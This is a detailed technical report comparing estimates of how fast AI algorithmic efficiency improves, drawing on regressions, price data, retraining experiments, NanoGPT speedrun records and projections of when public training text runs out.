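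Anson Ho and colleagues acknowledged in a 2024 paper that scaling and new methods had arrived together and were hard to separate. Ho went further in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, calling Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that efficiency improves severalfold each year, because different kinds of estimate point that way. But these estimates all rely on past models whose developers chose how much compute to use, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

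Ho compares two OpenAI models that took about the same compute to train, GPT-3 and the small open model gpt-oss-20b, so there is no need to estimate how much of the difference between them is due to compute. gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, and an estimate of the compute that GPT models without reasoning would have needed to match its score implies an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Calculating that rate still requires a curve of score against compute. The estimate also relies on a single pair of models, and a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, in which case the count leaves out some of the compute.

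### Holding the recipe or the developer fixed

Developers often train several sizes of a model with the same methods and data. Only scale differs within such a family, so comparing its models gives a cleaner measure of how much compute improves performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) bases its estimate on such comparisons.

The estimate requires a measure of capability that covers many years, but models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. It therefore combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assuming that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even models with no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities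 Index uses the same method.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much a model's capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, was 0.168. With k fixed at this value, each model's b can be calculated from its capability and compute. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

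| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency gain a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

The gain depends exponentially on 1/k, so a small difference in k changes the gain a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but see no strong reason to drop it. Using model families removes one source of bias, but the whole estimate then depends on 12 models from one company. It also assumes that compute helped every other developer, at every scale, as much as it helped Meta.

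Comparing models from the same developer is another way to control for differences in method. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) fitted a formula to the scores of 809 models, released between late 2022 and early 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The formula gives each developer its own level of efficiency and has separate terms for compute and for three release periods.

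Progress in shared methods between the first and last periods was equivalent to 7.5 times more compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, which implies a gain of roughly 3.5 times a year. But the estimate for the middle period is already as high as for the last one. All of the estimated improvement therefore came between the first and middle periods, so an annual rate wrongly suggests steady progress.

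Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency that neither release period nor developer explains. Among the main developers, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for both. Controlling for the developer therefore answers only part of Whitfill's objection, since a company can still scale up its best methods and leave others small.

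The two studies disagree about what drove progress at the frontier. In the Rosetta Stone estimate, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and the gain in b accounts for a little over half. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to scale. Their comparison runs from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 and excludes reasoning models, so it omits the period's main improvement in method. It also ends with a model that was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside guess of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses and still found that scale was the main driver.

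### Falling prices and the efficiency of inference

Developers rarely disclose training compute, but they publish their prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses these prices to estimate how fast inference is becoming more efficient. It multiplies archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark. This gives the cost of the whole benchmark, which can be high for a reasoning model even when its price per token is low, because it writes so many tokens.

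They then fitted price as a function of score and date, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Getting from prices to algorithms took two more steps:

1. Keep only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies compete to run them, so their prices should stay close to cost. These prices fell 4.6 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 times on the mathematics problems.
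2. Divide by the improvement in hardware. The cost of a given amount of computing fell 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, which leaves 3.2 and 3.3 times a year. The 90% interval for GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8.

This estimate depends heavily on which models are included. Including all open-weight models lowers the GPQA Diamond figure to 0.85, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7, which means no measurable progress. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers optimise many models for other goals, such as speed, and that a buyer who cares about cost would choose from the cheapest models anyway. This reasonably justifies the estimate as a measure of the best available efficiency, but not of the average model's efficiency.

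The rate also varied with the level of performance. Before any adjustment for hardware, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7 for the lowest. The hardware adjustment may be too small, since AI chips' inference performance has recently improved faster than their arithmetic speed. If hardware actually improved by a factor of 2 a year, algorithms would account for a factor of only 2.3 a year.

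Inference efficiency is also distinct from training efficiency, and developers can improve the first at the expense of the second by training small models for longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold in ways like this takes 10 to 100 times more training compute. Inference efficiency can therefore rise while training efficiency falls, so it may be partly coincidence that the estimates for inference and pretraining are both 3 times a year.

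### Catching up with earlier models

The highest estimates come from measuring a more practical quantity, the rate at which the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls once a model has reached it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated this without a model of scaling, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through their compute over time.

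The slopes have a median of 16 times a year. Their average on a logarithmic scale, with each level weighted by how much Scher trusted it, is 57 times a year. Using only the most reliable compute figures lowers the median to 13 and the average to 47. But the slopes vary widely, from 2 to 30,000 times a year.

The extreme slopes come from lines fitted to only a few points. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Scher accepts that nobody made methods ten times more efficient in that week. Epoch AI gives a similar example in which GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after a month with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. In both cases, xAI had used much more compute than it needed to reach that capability.

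Errors in the compute estimates also tend to raise the result. The method uses the lowest compute figure at each level, so a model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set the record. A few such errors led an early version of the analysis to estimate about 200 times a year. Scher corrected the errors he found, then removed influential models one at a time and found that no single model explains the high rates. Removing both Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the weighted average from 57 to 44 but does not change the median of 16.

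Scher's comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba is easier to check. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that training efficiency improved by roughly 40 times a year. However, the newer model is a reasoning model that writes many more tokens at a similar price per token, so it costs more to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

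Commenters on the post raised this point, along with the possibility that newer models benefit from training aimed at the benchmarks or have already seen the questions. Scher agreed that the last two were important limitations. He replied that reasoning comes from a new training technique and so counts as algorithmic progress, and that inference usually costs little compared with the value or danger of what a model can do. He forecast that the compute needed would fall 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. One critic, who thought the method overstated progress, forecast a fall of about 13-fold on the same measure.

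### Why the answers range from 3 to 60 times a year

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | GPQA Diamond score, for inference | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, shared progress only | about 3.5× | |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability score, without distilled models | 6× | 1–50× |
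| Scher, median | Index score, with distilled models | 16× | |
| Scher, weighted mean | Index score, with distilled models | 57× | |

The rates further down the table include more sources of improvement. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only pretraining and measures loss on ordinary text. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which can improve a model's answers to exam questions far more than its prediction of Wikipedia articles.

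Reasoning models are the clearest case of a single jump having a big effect on an estimate that covers only two years. A 2025 study by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, found that reasoning was as large an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. They put the gain at roughly 10 times on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Progress of 3 times a year gives a factor of 9 over two years. Multiplying by 10 for reasoning gives 90, or 9.5 times a year. The same jump spread over the 11 years of the 2024 study would have raised its rate only from 2.7 to about 3.3 times a year.

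Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can account for much of the rest. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, or about 33 times less. That figure excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. In Mertens and colleagues' figures, the compute of the smallest model from the main developers to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, but the final record-holder was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs.

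Ho, Denain and colleagues leave out distilled models to measure what a training run achieves with its own compute. Scher includes them because companies that are catching up do learn from stronger models. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing capability, but the leading developer has no stronger model to learn from. Catch-up rates are therefore the relevant ones for predicting how soon smaller companies can match today's best models, and they overstate how fast the best models would improve on fixed compute.

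Better data blurs the distinction further. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, and progress of 10 times a year would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency between them. Anson Ho finds that hard to believe of two networks with such similar designs. He suspects that most of the gain came from data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they cared about. He thinks some probably came from methods whose benefit grows with scale. Data aimed at a benchmark can also raise a model's score by more than it improves performance on other tasks. Ho expects this to exaggerate progress only slightly, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

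Current best guesses differ in what they include. Ho estimates a gain of 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, for all of training, including post-training and better data. Tadepalli averages the inference estimate of Gundlach and colleagues with three based on training and gets 2.5 times a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. One of those three comes from a retraining experiment in which the gains that do not depend on scale are only 9% a year. Over three years, a gain of 2.5 times a year compounds to about 16 times, and 10 times a year compounds to 1,000 times.

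## Algorithmic efficiency, tested by retraining models

Researchers can also measure the gain from a new method by training one model with it and another with an old method, on the same text, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because they set the compute themselves, this avoids the selection bias that Whitfill described in the regressions. They can also change one component at a time to learn which changes mattered.

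The drawback of retraining is the amount of compute it takes. Each method needs many runs, because bad settings can make a good method look bad, and the old method needs the most compute. If a new method is 700 times as efficient at 10²² FLOP, a direct test would take 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the old method alone. The experiments described here therefore stop at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, one fifty-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. Their results may not hold at larger scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

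### Removing improvements one at a time

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 that the 8-month doubling time implies. Hans Gundlach also led the study of falling prices, but here the researchers trained models instead of analysing past ones. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a modern model with its older equivalent and measured the loss of efficiency.

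The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. For each version the researchers tried several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. They then compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
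| AdamW optimizer | SGD optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layernorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, and an optimizer is the rule for adjusting the model's parameters based on its errors.

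Even these modest gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. Based on the separate ablations, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. Measured against the older LSTM design, the combined gain was 7.9-fold instead of the predicted 21.7-fold. This is probably because components from the same period work well together, so an old component does more harm in a new model than in a model of its own period. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the 1.33 figure to 2.7.

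For improvements that are hard to test in such small models, the paper relies on earlier studies. It allows a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the combined gain gives 60 in the paper's first version and would give 76 with the revised 7.9. Both totals leave a factor of about 300 or more unexplained.

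### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the missing factor appears only at larger scale. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 million to 11.2 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million, then fitted a curve of loss against compute to the best runs of each type. The LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4. By contrast, the retro and modern transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate as each other, as did transformers trained with the two optimizers.

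A scale-dependent improvement of this kind changes the slope of the scaling curve. Suppose that the part of the loss above the unavoidable minimum falls with compute C in these two ways:

old method: 3.4 × (C / (6 × 10¹⁵))^−0.075

new method: 3.4 × (C / 10¹⁵)^−0.10

The old method needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.4 and the new one needs 10¹⁵, so the new method is 6 times as efficient at that loss. Halving the remaining loss takes 1,000 times more compute with the new method (1,000^−0.10 ≈ 0.5) and 10,000 times more with the old one (10,000^−0.075 ≈ 0.5), so the efficiency gain grows tenfold with each halving.

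| Compute, new method | Loss above the minimum | Compute needed by the old method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3.40 | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6× |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.70 | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 60× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.85 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 600× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.43 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 6,000× |

In general, the gain grows as C^(q/p − 1), where C is training compute, p is the old exponent and q is the new one. Here, the gain grows as the cube root of compute. If developers multiply training compute by 4.2 each year, the measured gain grows by a factor of 1.6 each year, even though the method is the same in every row.

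These invented numbers follow much the same pattern as the paper's. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a fixed modern transformer design, trained with more compute each year, appears to become 63% more efficient annually when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore well defined only when the researcher specifies the reference method and the amount of compute.

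Switching from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's is also scale-dependent, though it does not simply change the exponent. The two rules give similar results at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested and diverge beyond them. Combining this calculation with the LSTM comparison and extrapolating to the compute of leading models gives the following totals in the paper's first version:

| Change | Gain by 2023 | Gain by 2025 |
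|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 725× | 846× |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Everything else measured | 2.6× | 2.6× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

The total triples between 2023 and 2025 only because the models are larger, with no new entries in the list. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 89% of the 2023 total. The remaining difference from 22,000 is a factor of about 3, which better data, better tokens and many small innovations could explain. A November 2026 revision of the paper lowers the 2023 total to 3,360 and the scale-dependent share to 88%.

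### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The measured difference in slope is real at small scale, but the large totals depend on extrapolating it far beyond the experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the extrapolation reaches 10²³. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the result. In the example above, an old exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.075 would cut the gain at 10²¹ FLOP from 600 to about 190.

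The LSTM's exponent is also less reliable than the transformer's. The paper's transformer exponent of 0.094 falls within the 0.092 to 0.106 range that an earlier study found with the same way of splitting text, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs to compare with. Training settings can also make a large difference. The standard LSTM recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and removing it lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years finding the best way to scale transformers, and similar effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

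The paper's fit implies that the transformer was about 91 times as efficient as the LSTM at the compute levels of 2017. An earlier study cited in the paper provides a partial check at this intermediate scale, with an estimate of 20 to 50 times at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both estimates indicate that the gain had grown well beyond 6 times, but the extrapolation may already be too high at this scale.

Other evidence suggests that the paper understates scale dependence. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models keeps growing with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, while the paper assumes a constant twofold gain. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a post announcing the paper, says many comparisons underestimate the gain because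 they give both designs the same ratio of training data to parameters, although a mixture-of-experts model needs more data for each parameter it uses. The commenter reads another study as showing that, with the right amounts of data, the gain is threefold when the model runs one in eight of its experts and sixfold when it runs one in thirty-two.

Scale dependence cannot explain all of the recent improvement in models. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale dependence. The retraining experiments also leave out post-training, where much of the recent improvement happened.

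### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked how much progress would remain if compute had never grown. Using the paper's first version, it compared the 21,400-fold efficiency gain at the frontier with a 155-fold gain for a model that always uses 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed level of compute, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months from 2017 to 2025, compared with every 7 months at the frontier.

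This result depends on the years chosen. The LSTM in the experiments uses methods available in 2012, and Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 when they compare their total with the 22,000-fold estimate. A 155-fold gain over the 11 years to 2023 means that efficiency doubled every 18 months. The paper's discussion also mentions a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would make progress even slower. Forethought's main point still holds, because every version of the calculation gives a rate well below the frontier rate.

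Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM, which developers could do only once. Without that switch, the paper's remaining improvements give a 2.6-fold gain over eight years, a doubling time of nearly six years. As Forethought acknowledges, the 13-month figure thus averages one large jump with much slower improvement. It is also specific to 10¹⁸ FLOP and would differ at another compute budget.

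The calculation is also limited to pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better at scale too, because a model too weak to complete any of its tasks produces no successes to reward, but it has no experiment that measures this. If scale dependence extends to post-training, a limit on the size of training runs would slow progress more than the usual estimate of a threefold improvement a year suggests, and companies with small budgets would gain much less from new methods than the largest labs. The implications for AI that speeds up its own research depend on the same uncertain assumption.

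### Better data against better models

In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that retrained models on different data sets, which Gundlach and colleagues had not done. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and one public text data set, from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They then trained recipes from one year on data from another, so that they could hold either the recipe or the data fixed while the other improved.

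OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb is far larger and draws on crawls of the whole web, from which a trained classifier selects text that should improve models. The model changes included new optimizers, position encodings and normalisation.

The runs used five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, the researchers looked for the best balance between model size and amount of data. They ranked the models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They could not use loss because it depends on the text being predicted. The compute gain is the factor by which a newer recipe or data set reduces the compute needed for a given OLMES score.

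| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data, same model recipe | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe, same data | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× |

The total in the last row is the annual rate compounded over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44, so improvements in data and models overlap heavily when measured as savings in compute. The researchers still describe the two as mostly independent, because adding a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. That regression used one run for each combination of model and data, all at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it does not imply that compute savings multiply.

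The OLMES benchmark favours some kinds of training data. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's specialised sources add variety but resemble the English prose of OLMES questions less than ordinary web pages do. A programming test would favour different data and might well reverse the order. The 12-fold gain therefore measures only how much better the newer text prepares a small model for exam-style questions.

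Scale could shift the balance in either direction. Small models can absorb little, so they benefit from careful selection, while large models can learn from a much wider range of text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers of large models have to repeat it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed larger comparisons that point the same way. At 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most common web data sets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although the creators of the best one claimed a 10-fold gain.

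The 3.7 may also understate how much model improvements matter at scale. Many of them keep large training runs stable, save memory or make long inputs practical, which helps little in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also gave every model the same tokenizer and input length, so it could not measure gains from either. It starts in 2019, so it excludes the transformer itself. It is good evidence that data improved faster than model design for small models on easy tests, but weak evidence about the split between the two at the frontier.

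### The NanoGPT speedruns

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides an unusually complete record of improvements at one small scale. Entrants train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on a standard sample of web text falls to 3.28, and the fastest time wins. The starting point was a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes to train a copy of GPT-2's smallest version, which has 124 million parameters.

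The NanoGPT speedrun record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By May 2026 it was 81.2 seconds, 33 times as fast as when the speedrun began two years earlier.

An entrant can save time by doing fewer calculations or by doing the same ones faster. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut the record time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting low-level code so that the chips loaded data from memory more efficiently and repeated less work. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, reports the 81.2-second record, in which a small change to the attention mechanism let the team drop 30 training steps and save 0.6 seconds. Doing fewer calculations raises algorithmic efficiency as other studies define it, because it reduces FLOP, while faster code mostly raises the share of the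 chips' peak speed that a run achieves.

The early records came mainly from changes to the model and its optimizer. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the changes that cut training time from 45 minutes to 7.8, a 5.8-fold gain. Spreading work across the chips, upgrading the PyTorch software and using a more compact number format together made training 1.33 times faster. New architecture, a new optimizer called Muon and better settings account for the remaining factor of 4.3.

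A reconstruction of the FLOP used for each record attributes even less to faster code, only about a 1.1-times speedup over the whole competition to 2026. The two figures are compatible because Muon reduced the number of training steps but made each step slower, and a later record recovered some of the lost time. The reconstruction is rough, because AI models estimated much of the data from the competitors' logs. Karpathy's starting program was also already highly optimised, which left little room for gains from faster code.

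Most of the 33-fold gain in two years, which is far faster than the usual estimates, came from catching up with existing ideas. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, divided the first 31-fold gain into a factor of 6.7 from ideas that entrants imported, 3.0 from ideas they adapted and 1.6 from ideas they invented. Since the starting point was essentially a 2019 model design, it makes more sense to spread the gain over seven years, which gives about 1.65 times a year. That is close to the 1.57 in the experiment with yearly recipes and data sets, although the speedrun should show a smaller gain because it holds the data fixed.

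Some of the difference probably comes from tuning to the competition. With thousands of attempts at the same model size and target, entrants can find settings that work nowhere else. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two AI agents work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 runs and reduced the best human result from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a saving of 2%. Other discoveries do work elsewhere. Developers used Muon to train Kimi K2, a leading Chinese model, and a parallel speedrun with a model of 350 million parameters shows similar gains.

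### What counts as algorithmic progress

The experiments give lower rates than the regressions partly because they include fewer kinds of improvement. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, optimizer | The transformer and Chinchilla's rule, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
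| Longer inputs | Attention that needs less memory | Very important, but he has no estimate |
| Fitting the hardware | Parallel training, faster code | Large savings at first, then a ceiling |
| Data | Expert writing, filtering, distillation | Important for benchmarks, size unknown |
| New kinds of training | Reinforcement learning, images | Important, but not really efficiency |

A factor of 10 since 2018 is about 30% a year. Byrnes's figure is a guess, and it is higher than Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the same category because he includes improvements they did not test.

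He uses the categories to challenge two well-known claims of rapid progress. He argues that the 8-month doubling time largely reflects the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs as models became larger. One commenter objects that the regression includes many models from after 2018, at different dates and scales, so it should find no progress if later models with the same compute were no better. That objection would be decisive if the data contained only transformers, but the fit also covers older designs and assumes that better methods save the same share of compute at every scale. It can therefore still count a steeper slope as steady progress, though how far it does so is unclear.

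The other claim is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects Amodei's figure counts some improvements twice. For example, a lab might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, buy more chips, and fall to 40% because the larger system spends more time on communication. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they may describe this as a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an estimate that already counts the new chips at 60% includes that gain, so adding it again would count it twice.

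Published figures support the view that this work mostly prevents losses. A reader of Byrnes's first draft listed large training runs that reached 30% of peak speed in 2019, 46% in 2022, and about 40% and 55% in two 2024 systems. But Byrnes's explanation of Amodei's figure is still speculation. Amodei was guessing the current rate, not the rate over the previous seven years, and some of the gains he had in mind may have come from data.

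The same commenter thought the estimate for the core method was too low because Gundlach and colleagues had tested only about six of more than 40 innovations. Muon alone might contribute a factor of 2. One of the paper's researchers replied that Muon and most of the others came after 2023, when the study period ends. Another reader argued that reinforcement learning does count as efficiency, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. By that definition, Byrnes's last category would add a lot to the total, as reasoning models did in the regressions on benchmark scores.

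Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, Karpathy's program for training a small chatbot. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and that nanochat beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold, or by a factor of 2.5 each year. Byrnes suggests that this is the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, a 5-fold gain from better learning methods, a 2.5-fold gain from better use of the hardware and an 8-fold gain from better data.

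Only the total was measured, and other divisions would fit it equally well. But the experiment with yearly recipes and data sets, published seven months later, found a similar pattern, with 3.7 for models and 12.0 for data. If Byrnes's division is roughly right, learning methods and data together reduced the FLOP needed by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 times a year. The rest of the fall in cost came from cheaper and better-used chips. Anyone who multiplies algorithmic efficiency by hardware growth has to leave these chip gains out of the efficiency figure to avoid counting them twice.

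## How much training data there is and what repeating it costs

If a developer spent all its extra compute on a larger model, the data penalty in the scaling law would stay the same and soon make up most of the avoidable loss. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter therefore increases model size and data together. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives the number of tokens D that a compute budget C calls for:

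D = √(20C / 6)

The number of training tokens needed grows with the square root of training compute, so if compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 5 times a year, the tokens needed grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year.

If xAI had used all of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining, the rule would have given a model with 2 trillion parameters, trained on about 41 trillion tokens. If that token count grew 2.2 times a year, it would reach 300 trillion about two and a half years later (ln (300/41) / ln 2.236 = 2.5).

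Several assumptions in this calculation don't hold in real training. Many developers use more than 20 tokens per parameter to save on inference. DeepSeek says its V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and The Decoder reports that it was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and the 20-token rule would give less than 6 trillion tokens for that much compute.

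Reinforcement learning reduces the amount of text needed, since it uses compute on tasks instead. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, the other half would require 29 trillion tokens rather than 41 trillion.

The rule also assumes that every token is new. Our World in Data (2026) defines a dataset's size by counting each item once, however often the model sees it, while D counts every token the model processes. If a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens four times, D is 40 trillion, but experiments are needed to show whether this works as well as training on 40 trillion different tokens.

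### The stock of public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have put on the public web and when developers will have used it all. Their 2024 revision has five steps:

1. Count the pages. They put Google's search index at about 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.
2. Measure the text on each page. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text.
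3. Convert bytes to tokens, at about 4 bytes each. The central values multiply to about 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that varies all the inputs gives a median of 510 trillion.
4. Remove poor text. Based on filtering experiments, they assume that developers can use 10% to 40% of the web's text without harming performance.
5. Allow for repetition, which they assume can multiply the value of the remaining text by 3 to 5.

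The paper's central estimate of the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, which comes from keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting each four times. Only about 100 trillion of these are unique, so the estimate depends heavily on how useful repeated text is for training.

| Source | Trillion tokens, median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
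| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images, converted to text tokens | 300 | |
| Video, converted to text tokens | 1,350 | |

Villalobos and colleagues used a different method for the whole web. They estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled this by the number of users in other years, and added up the yearly amounts.

The demand projection averages two forecasts. One extends the historical growth in dataset sizes, about 2.4 times a year, and the other applies the Chinchilla rule to a forecast of training compute. In the median projection, demand reaches the effective stock of training data in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A training run would then use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule implies, they reach the limit about a year earlier.

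The date when training data runs out is less uncertain than the size of the stock because demand grows fast. With demand growing 2.2 times a year, doubling the stock would delay exhaustion by only about 10 months. An error in the growth rate of demand would change the date more.

Fortune (2024) reports that the 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2026, and that the date was moved back to account for better use of existing data, including repeated training on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite evidence that carefully filtered web pages can train better models than curated collections do, which greatly enlarges the stock of usable text.

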